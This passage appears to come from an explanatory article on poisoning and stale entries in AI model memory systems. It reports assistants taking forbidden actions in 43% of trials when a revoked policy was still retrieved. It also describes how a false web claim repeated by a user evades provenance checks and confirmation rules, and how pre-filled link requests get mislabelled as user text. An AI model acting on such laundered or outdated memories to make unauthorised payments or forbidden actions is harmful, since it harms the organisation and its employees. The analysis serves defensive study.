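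Graphiti in its normal configuration and Mem0 with a non-default setting returned both policies, and each time they ranked the old one first. The assistants took the forbidden action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43%. Any check of origin would pass the old policy, because the organisation wrote it. Hiding entries that the system had marked as revoked cut the forbidden actions to zero.

That filter works only if a person or program has marked the entry. When Shen and colleagues supplied the change as ordinary text and left the software to detect the contradiction, Mem0, LangMem and a third system, cognee, did not mark the old policy as revoked in any of the nine scenarios. A false fact from a trusted source would also be unmarked if nobody had corrected it yet.

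Users are also trusted sources, and they can repeat what they have read. If an employee reads the travel advisory and tells the assistant that ABC Travel Support handles emergencies, the web page's claim becomes a user statement. Aegis would rank it with the rest of the employee's conversations. Louck's system would let it be used for a payment without asking for confirmation, because the two-source rule applies only to values from outside content. Even when the software does ask, an employee who believes the advisory will approve the payment.

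The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found create the same problem even when the employee holds no false belief. Software that labels text by channel would record the pre-filled request as the user's words, unless it also records that the text came from a link. A company that logs clicks on such links could use the log to correct the label afterwards.
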